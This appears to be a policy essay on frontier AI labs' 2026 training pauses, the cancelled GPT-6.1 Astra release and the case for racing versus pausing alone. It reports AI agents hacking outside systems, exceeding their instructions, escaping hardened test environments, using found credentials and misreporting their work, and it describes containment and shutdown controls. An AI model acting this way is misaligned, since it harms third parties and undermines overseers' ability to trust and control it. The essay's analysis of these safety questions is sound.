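The known harm was minor. Agents found developer keys for the Department of Education's data but gathered only public information. In another case, agents found freely available information involving the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

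These events happened in the summer, so they don't show that the August measures failed. But OpenAI was still discovering what its agents had done weeks after it restarted its largest run and released Astra. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

The White House was not forcing OpenAI to stop. That week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though some lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the labs to slow down.

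### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

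*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Both may well have had the same source, because an agent that keeps going when something blocks it will finish more tasks but will also push past deliberate restrictions more often.

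OpenAI cancelled the model's release, although Beaumont described the decision as a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. The company planned instead to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

Jain based her explanation on a comparison with the model's predecessor, not on a danger threshold or what rivals' models could do. This comparison is easy to apply because the lab can run the same tests on both models, and it stops standards from slipping between versions. But it would allow the release of a model that was just as deceptive as the last one and much more capable, even though each deception could then do more damage.

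The comparison also shows that one model's good results are weak evidence about how the next model will behave. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, but 25 days after releasing it, the company cancelled its successor for behaving worse.

OpenAI had a separate check for internal use, which cancelling the launch did not by itself restrict. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had added an alignment evaluation that could block Astra and similar models from internal use. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company as well. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed the internal check and then failed the test for release, OpenAI was applying a lower standard to its staff's use than to the public's.

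### Offline training and slower releases

On the day it cancelled the release, OpenAI published guidelines on safety documentation for training runs, which described full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power as "an aspirational north star". So when it halted training in September, it did not yet have a finished standard for resuming.

By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had resumed frontier training with stronger defences, so the September halt had probably ended by then. OpenAI had built offline training environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Finding these weaknesses before a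 less cooperative model did was useful, but the results also show that restarting a run because of isolation alone would be risky.

OpenAI agreed with that conclusion in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the Hugging Face breach had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

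OpenAI set out the whole system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely before and during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse when customers use them. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training now takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

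That is a clear improvement on the August procedure, which allowed staff up to 30 minutes to assess an alert. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the instruction, so the system still depends on detecting the problem first.

OpenAI also said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

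### Sacrifice, repair or a cheap cancellation

| | August pause | September halt | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach at Hugging Face; doubt about Astra's hacking ability | Agents exceeding instructions on government websites | More deception and unauthorised action than GPT-6 Astra |
| Stage | Training and internal research | Training | Shortly before release |
| Length | Two weeks for models meant for deployment; until 28 August for the largest run | Probably four weeks at most | Permanent |
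| Cost | Research delays, new infrastructure and continuing monitoring | Training time | One product launch |
| Condition for restarting | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | None; a later model replaced it |

The August pause looks mainly like a security repair. OpenAI's first measures closed the routes its models had used to get out, and it began them before it had any finding about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted it was tightening its standards as models became more capable, not simply reacting to the breach. That is partly true, since the August finding led to further restrictions on a model that had nothing to do with the breach, and OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after the two-week halt ended. But OpenAI's models had just hacked another firm,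 so it would have needed to secure its systems whatever it thought about long-term risk.

Even though OpenAI paused to make a repair, it sacrificed research time while Anthropic was publicly saying that it had no need to stop and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of pausing for a fixed period. OpenAI did roughly that, although it set the standards itself and decided when it had met them.

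OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. Several senior staff responsible for safety or ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He nevertheless considered OpenAI's effort legitimate. The self-interest makes the pause weaker evidence of altruism, but it is encouraging for the public if employees can give a lab a strong reason to stop.

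GPT-6.1 Astra better fits the description of a cancellation that cost the lab little. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. OpenAI therefore had plenty to sell, and it was already short of the chips to serve Astra's users. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so a lab with no interest in safety might have held it back too. The timing was also convenient, since AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

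However, OpenAI could not be sure in September that its next model would pass. It gave up improvements that customers would have paid for, and customers had to wait until November for a replacement. But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did not itself stop OpenAI from developing the next model. The training halt already under way probably set it back more in the race.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's rivals kept putting out models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. Even so, OpenAI remained in the leading group after stopping training twice and cancelling a release. It has not yet had to choose between restarting training and falling clearly behind.

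## The argument for staying in the race

A lab that has to choose between resuming a risky training run and falling behind can argue that falling behind would leave the world less safe. Anthropic has made this argument most openly, including when it dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, but any lab could use it. The argument has two parts. The replacement argument is that somebody else would soon build the same model and handle it worse. The influence argument is that a lab at the frontier can make AI safer in ways it couldn't from outside.

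Together they need four premises:

1. If the lab stops, its rivals will soon reach the same capability.
2. Those rivals would be less careful.
3. Safety research, influence on the rules and the money for both require a place at the frontier.
4. The lab adds less to the speed and danger of AI than the good it does by staying.

Even if the first three are true, staying could still do more harm than good, so a lab that relies on this argument also has to defend the fourth.

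### How soon rivals would catch up

The companies that sell access to closed models are close to each other in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score. Among models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. On the same scale, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. At that rate, the 4-point gap between OpenAI and Meta would equal very roughly two months.

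Those were only the models on sale, and Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally. OpenAI previewed a model in the same class perhaps 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Open-weight models are further behind, but not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, finding when a publicly sold closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

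Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models' cybersecurity skills using a version of Epoch AI's index.

| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
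| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore look closer than they are, partly because developers tune them to well-known tests. For a lab worried about hacking, the cybersecurity figure is more relevant than the general ones.

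The evidence that rivals would get there "soon" is good if "soon" means within months, but it is much weaker evidence that the frontier would move just as fast without the leader. The lag measures how quickly a company can reach a point another has already reached, which is easier than getting there first. The follower knows the goal is achievable, and it can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff and train its own model on the leader's model's answers. The three closed models in Raschka's December comparison are all Anthropic's, so his figures show how fast others follow the lab that would be leaving the race.

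Stopping would also gain time even if the followers needed no help. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival in capability, and both take three months to advance one level. If the leader reaches level 1 today and continues, it reaches level 2 in three months. If it stops today, the rival reaches level 1 in three months and level 2 in six, so the world gets level 2 and every level after it three months later than it otherwise would. In this simple case, the time gained equals the leader's lead. The gain would be larger if the rival slowed down with nobody to follow, and smaller if it picked up the leader's customers, chips and researchers.

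The true lead may also be longer than the public one because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use 105 days before it released Fable 5. If that version would have scored as well as Fable 5, Ergo was about 282 days behind Anthropic's internal model, rather than 177.

Defenders of staying in the race can reply that the right comparison is with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not open-weight models, because both labs can advance the frontier themselves and would take over the lead. On that comparison, the delay is closer to two or three months than nine. That seems right, but two or three months is still longer than the six weeks that Amodei considers substantial.

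### How careful the rivals would be

Anthropic's rivals differ a lot from one another. If the lead passed to xAI, whose framework has the least detail, or to a lab that publishes its weights, the second premise would look strong.

But OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the labs most likely to take Anthropic's place, and the case against them is weaker. On paper, OpenAI's rules on stopping are stricter than Anthropic's current ones, and Google DeepMind has broadly similar thresholds and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 comparison criticised frameworks across the industry, not only those of the laggards.

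The companies' accidents look similar too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these records that one company is safe and the other reckless.

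A defender might answer that rivals behave as well as they do partly because Anthropic is in the race. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first policy, and that some companies now use filters similar to its own against biological weapons.

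I think this reply only half succeeds, because influence of this kind weakens the replacement argument. The more of Anthropic's practices its rivals have adopted, the less the world loses if they replace it. A defender has to argue that the rivals would abandon those practices once Anthropic was gone. They might, but Anthropic loosened its own promises while still in the race, so its presence doesn't guarantee that standards hold.

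This argument is also subject to bias, because staff at every lab can sincerely believe that the other labs are less careful, and they can't all be right.

### What a lab can do only at the frontier

Some safety research needs the best models. In April 2026, researchers with access only to Opus 4.6 would have badly underestimated how well Mythos Preview could write exploits. OpenAI needed its strongest models to find the escape routes from its hardened test environments. Nobody can study how a model hides incriminating reasoning until a model can do it.

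The case for needing a frontier model is weaker for other safety work. Researchers can use small models to start developing many of the methods for looking inside neural networks. Anthropic needed real customers and real attackers to build its filters that block help with biological weapons, but it did not obviously need the most capable model in the world.

Racing can even make the research worse. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models helped people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

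A shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models strengthens the argument that rivals would catch up if a lab paused, but weakens the argument that safety researchers need a frontier lab. If an open-weight model matches the frontier of three months ago, researchers can download something close to a frontier model without joining a company that is racing to build one. They can also inspect it and train it further, which customers of a closed model can't.

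The best reply is that three months can be too long to wait. Someone has to find a new danger before the model goes on sale, and researchers can't learn what has gone wrong in Claude by studying an open-weight model from Moonshot. Only the lab that trains a model can change how it trains it. This justifies having careful researchers inside whichever labs are at the frontier, but it doesn't by itself justify adding another lab or keeping one in first place.

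The claim that staying in the race lets a lab influence rules has the best public record of any part of the argument, because Anthropic assessed it when it replaced its policy in February 2026. Anthropic counted as successes the similar frameworks at other labs and the laws in California, New York and the EU that require companies to publish such documents. It had also hoped that other companies and governments would act when a model crossed a danger threshold, but its tests were too ambiguous to persuade them. It wrote that government action had been slow and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level".

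Anthropic's success, then, was mostly in getting others to put their safety commitments in writing. That has some value, since California can now fine a company that breaks its own published framework. But Anthropic didn't have to be in front to do this. When it published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model available. Anthropic seems to have needed only to be close enough for others to take it seriously.

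Leading the race has not guaranteed influence in Washington either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War named the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

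This dispute can be read as evidence for or against staying in the race. Having a good model gave Anthropic a chance to take a stand, but not much power to make it succeed. A lab with a mediocre model would have had nothing to refuse, and a refusal would hardly have made the news. But the government could still punish Anthropic, and the company now warns investors that customers may delay or forgo buying its products because of the dispute.

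### What stopping would cost

Money is the most concrete reason to stay in the race. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter.

The filing also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's shares rose in value. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year and about $131 billion on hand, so it may have had room to slow down despite the loss.

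Suppose Anthropic stopped training new models for three months but kept selling its current ones, and its revenue stayed flat instead of growing by another 45 percent. By a rough calculation, it would lose about $7.6 billion in sales that quarter, equal to 6 percent of its cash. The eventual cost would be higher because growth would resume from a lower base, and some customers might leave altogether. Still, a company in that position could afford the lost sales that quarter.

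How much a lab loses by holding back a model depends on how quickly customers notice that its models have fallen behind, and they seem to notice quickly. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users. If so, a lab that loses customers would lose training data for its next model as well as income.

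A long pause would be much harder to survive. Anthropic has made some $750 billion in computing commitments by Mills's account, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others, speed up its debt repayments and threaten its access to chips. If revenue shrank for a year while these bills continued, Anthropic might no longer have a frontier lab when the pause ended. A lab that claims it can't afford to stop makes that claim more true by signing such contracts.

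Investors could add to the pressure. Anthropic told them that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. But investors can't outvote the people who run the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Investors would have to apply pressure indirectly, by selling their shares or declining to fund the next round of chip purchases.

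This means Anthropic's leaders could legally accept a costly pause, and they couldn't blame the shareholders if they decided against one.

Critics suspect that labs came up with this argument to justify pursuing money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to stop the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Fudan University (2026) describes similar suspicions about Anthropic's call in June for the major labs to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, which came days after the company reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The timing proves little, because a company growing this fast is nearly always about to raise money. But the financial incentive is real, and it is a good reason to want the estimates in the next part of the argument to come from people who don't own shares.

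### A break-even calculation

The fourth premise is about size, so it helps to put in some numbers. The ones below are invented and only illustrate how the argument works. Staying in the race lowers the chance of catastrophe if

*B* > *s* × *h* + *r*

where

- *B* is the reduction in risk from the lab's presence, through its research, its example and its influence on rules;
- *s* is the number of months by which the lab speeds up the frontier;
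- *h* is the risk that each extra month of preparation would remove;
- *r* is the risk that the lab's own models add.

Suppose that by staying in the race the lab brings the frontier forward by two months, each lost month of preparation raises the risk by half a percentage point, and the lab's own models add 0.4 points. Staying then adds 2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4 points of risk, and the lab has to reduce the risk by more than that in other ways to justify staying.

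Whether 1.4 percentage points is a lot depends on the size of the danger. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The lab would have to remove about a seventh of the risk if the risk without it were 10 percent, or about an eighteenth if it were 25 percent.

| Months by which the lab speeds the frontier (*s*) | *B* must exceed | As a share of a 10 percent risk | As a share of a 25 percent risk |
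|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 points | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 14% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 24% | 9.6% |

If the lab's participation speeds up the race by half a month, most of the risk it adds comes from its own models, so better safeguards would strengthen its case for staying more than slowing down would. If it speeds up the race by four months, the speedup accounts for five-sixths of the added risk. Even a lab whose own models added no risk would then have to remove 2 points of risk elsewhere to offset the speedup.

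The value of *h* matters as much as *s*, and people disagree about it even more. If governments and researchers would waste the extra months, *h* is close to zero and racing is fairly easy to justify. If safety researchers have the best tools and the most to learn in the months just before very capable AI, *h* could be well above half a point. If *h* is 1 point a month, a lab that speeds the frontier by two months would have to remove 2.4 points.

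Nobody has measured *s* either, but the data on gaps between labs gives a starting point. If a leader is 80 days ahead of its nearest rival and the rival keeps the same pace, the leader's departure would delay the frontier by about 2.6 months. Using the other numbers above, staying would then have to remove about 1.7 points of risk. On this estimate, a lab in second place has a much lower *s*, because the leader would get there first regardless. Its *s* is still above zero, because a close second pushes the leader to hurry.

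A lab could compromise by staying just behind the leader. It would keep most of its research and influence while speeding up the race less. Anthropic's history fits this reasonably well, since it had the most influence on other labs' policies when it was not in the lead. The commercial problem is that customers pay for the best model, and Anthropic has told investors that it needs to have it. A lab that aims for second place may fall much further behind.

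The four quantities also aren't independent, and I think overlooking this is the most common way the argument favors the labs too much. A lab will play down its effect on speed by saying that it is one company among several and that its absence would hardly slow the frontier, then defend its influence by saying that rivals copy it and lawmakers listen to it. Both can be true to some extent, because a company may affect safety standards more than the pace of research. But rivals who copy its filters can also copy its training methods, so the lab needs to explain why they would copy only the filters.

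### Whether the argument could ever tell a lab to stop

In principle, the argument for staying in the race could also justify stopping. Suppose a lab's presence removes 2 points of risk but adds 1 point by speeding up the race. The lab should stop once its own models add more than 1 further point, or sooner if its influence fades, because its presence then removes less risk.

In practice, *r* is a marginal risk, so it shrinks as rivals release similar models. Every lab could therefore use the argument to justify continuing while the total danger rises. A lab could also count the rising danger as a reason to stay, since a responsible company at the frontier seems more valuable when things look worse.

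The argument constrains a lab most when no other lab has a comparably dangerous model. Mythos Preview came close to this case in April 2026. No rival was known to have a model like it, so a general release would have added nearly all of the danger. Anthropic held it back, then released a model of the same class in June once it had safeguards. Both decisions fit the argument, but even in this case it did not lead Anthropic to pause.

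Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI has said that it expects to pause again. Neither company has published an estimate of how much good it does by staying in the race, or said how low that estimate would have to fall before it stopped. Without a published estimate, outsiders can't distinguish a lab that has made one from a lab that would continue whatever the result.

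The formula also compares staying in the race with leaving for good, but a lab usually has to decide only whether to stop for a few weeks. It could keep most of the benefits of staying through a pause that short. Suppose a leader with an 80-day lead pauses for six weeks. No rival overtakes it, and the frontier arrives about 1.4 months later, which lowers risk by 0.7 points at half a point a month. If the lab's presence removes 2 points of risk, the pause would increase risk overall only if it destroyed more than about a third of the lab's influence. A loss that large seems unlikely, since OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 and was still in the leading group that November.

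## The argument for stopping alone

A pause of a few weeks by one lab delays the frontier by a few weeks at most. People who want a lab to stop alone therefore usually hope the sacrifice will also convince governments and the public that the danger is real, take pressure off rivals, or make the lab's later promises easier to believe. Some also argue that building a very dangerous model is wrong even if somebody else would build it anyway.

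### What a lone pause would involve

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared AI had hardly considered slowing it down, although they happily took on technical projects at least as ambitious. Four years later the argument is about who should slow down first. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes stopping alone, named that position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". In his description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, SURA holds that companies worried about controlling AI must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that their worried employees should resign, even from safety jobs. Alexander says the idea comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

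Alexander would prefer a pause that everybody joins, but he doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks a good outcome would depend on having careful companies at the frontier, and SURA would have removed them. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for a world without a general pause, but he still expects reasonable versions of SURA to do more good than harm in that world.

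In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander criticized a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a lab stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the lab resumes training. A June essay, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, proposes a three-month pause, with all of the company's resources going to safety and some way for outsiders to verify it.

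A lab that follows Irving's plan risks losing a few months of progress, while one that follows SURA exactly as written gives up its place at the frontier. The argument for staying in the race is therefore much weaker against Irving's plan.

A single lab could also stop immediately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes this, but concludes that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Antitrust law might prevent labs from agreeing to a joint pause, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, whereas a lab that stops on its own makes no agreement with a competitor.

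### One lab can release for everyone but can't stop for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that affects any group whose members can each act alone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one member overrates it enough to take it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member, even when everyone means well.

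Suppose *n* labs each have a model that would do more harm than good if any of them released it. Each lab has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a release to be safe, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41 percent. With ten labs it is 65 percent. Real labs read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors overlap, and the true figure for five labs would lie between 10 and 41 percent.

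Suppose one of the five labs decides never to release. There is still a 34 percent chance that at least one of the other four will, so the lab's restraint reduces the chance of a release by about a sixth. If the lab released the model instead, its decision would override the restraint of the other four, and publishing the weights would make the release irreversible.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people who could each act alone give some weight to the others' judgement before doing so. That is a good reason to hesitate over releasing a model when other labs are holding back, but a weaker reason to hesitate over pausing when they are carrying on, because a lab that pauses by mistake bears most of the harm itself and can start again. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, similarly argues that stopping AI development too little would be far worse than stopping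 it too much, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. A single lab can be less confident of recovering from a mistaken pause, since its customers may have left by the time it resumes.

### The sacrifice as evidence

Labs have warned about AI for years while making a great deal of money from it. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

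A pause is harder to fake than a warning because the lab loses sales. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the general logic using job applicants. An employer can learn something from a qualification if getting it is worth the trouble for able applicants but not for the rest. Labs similarly differ in what they gain from a pause. Suppose three months without training costs $7.6 billion in sales, the rough estimate given earlier for Anthropic, and earns $2 billion worth of good publicity. A lab that doesn't believe its own warnings would lose $5.6 billion overall. Only a lab that values the pause at more than that for other reasons, such as avoiding a disaster, would go through with it.

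For a pause to convince outsiders that a lab believes its model is dangerous, they have to know roughly what the lab gives up by pausing and be able to rule out other motives. In 2026 they often couldn't. OpenAI, for instance, also had a breach to repair and staff it might lose, and either could have been a reason to pause. Even a convincing pause shows only what the lab's leaders believe. They could be wrong, though they know more about their models than anyone outside.

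Governments responded after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal office for information security, called for a German AI safety institute. The June essay argues that the decision to withhold the model, and not its hacking ability alone, probably caused the stir. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's disclosures prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, and the president signed his order on frontier models eight weeks after the announcement. But Anthropic announced the model's hacking ability and the decision to withhold it on the same day, so nobody can say which one moved officials. They might have acted faster if the model had already been on sale.

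Officials' later responses had more to do with accidents than with what labs gave up by holding back. On 3 September 2026, about five weeks after Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, five state legislators called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) cites AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, but it doesn't mention any lab's pause. The labs' decisions to hold back hadn't persuaded Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't.

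Rivals moved further, at least in words. On 12 September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI had paused first, but the endorsements can't be attributed to that alone. In the weeks before, OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 lab employees had signed a petition, and Astra had been released.

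Within hours of Anthropic announcing its own delay on 30 November, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The public reaction InfoQ describes was mostly hostile. One commenter accused Anthropic of using the panic to win a bank-style federal charter. Comments under executives' posts are a poor sample of public opinion, but they show that people can mistake a real delay for lobbying.

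Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's policy rewrite, makes the most serious objection to stopping alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but can't yet show that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone for biological weapons in May 2025. Nine months later, after one large trial, it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. A lab that stops as soon as it gets worried would stop long before it could persuade anyone else. In the political climate of February 2026, Karnofsky expected a lone pause to make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and to help other developers raise money and recruit. He also thinks a call for a truce is more credible from a lab that is winning.

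This is a good argument against stopping at the first sign of danger, but a weaker one against stopping later. Karnofsky wrote before Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach, both of which were much easier for governments to grasp than an ambiguous biology trial. He also accepts that pausing alone could become the right choice, depending on the evidence and the political climate, and says he has written privately about when it would be.

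The reason a lab gives for stopping also matters. Oliver Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. But in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says it shouldn't do so merely because its old policy required it, since others would conclude that Anthropic had tripped over its own rules and wanted to hold everyone else back.

The unilateralist's curse does apply to stopping in one way. When several labs can raise the alarm, the most nervous will tend to go first. If that lab raises it too early and nothing happens, governments may discount the next warning, including one from a lab that waited for better evidence. A lab can limit this damage by publishing its evidence when it pauses, so that people can judge the warning on that evidence as well as on how much the lab gave up.

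### Less pressure on rivals

A leading lab may cut its testing short because a competitor could overtake it. If that competitor pauses, the leader can finish the tests and still launch first. The pause makes the world safer in this way only if the leader was hurrying because of that competitor and uses the extra time for safety.

The effect of stopping depends heavily on which lab stops. Suppose lab A leads lab B by three months, and lab C is one month behind B. If B stops, A's lead over its nearest active rival grows from three months to four. If A stops for good, B eventually takes the lead with C only one month behind, so B is under more pressure than A was. A pause by a close second is therefore more likely to reduce the pressure to race than a pause by the leader. One lab's departure changes little when several labs are close together, as they were in the spring of 2026.

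Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions such as extra monitoring. If the leading companies paused now, he writes, the trailing ones would catch up and strategies would get riskier. Although he is arguing against lone pauses, his premise supports one by the second-place lab, because it would give the leader a longer lead and more market power. The technology company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

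The obvious objection is that the rival gains more than time. Customers who want the best model will switch, ambitious researchers may follow them, and chips the paused lab no longer needs can go to whoever is still training. The transfer of chips is plausible, since a reader commenting on the June essay noted that xAI had sold a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. Karnofsky is sure that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a lone pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

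Irving's plan avoids much of this objection. A lab that keeps selling its current models, moves its researchers to safety and products, and uses its chips for both leaves very little for a competitor to take. But the more customers, staff and chips it keeps, the less its pause relieves the pressure on its rivals. They know it could start training again at any time, so they have almost as much reason to hurry as before.

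A paused lab could still help by doing safety research, which rivals can use whether or not they slow down. Grace built a simple model in which one side did best by putting all its effort into safety even though its opponent put everything into speed, because half the benefit of its safety work went to the opponent. She chose the numbers herself and says the results are sensitive to them. For a real lab, the benefit would depend largely on whether rivals wanted the research and could apply it to their own models.

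### A record of having stopped

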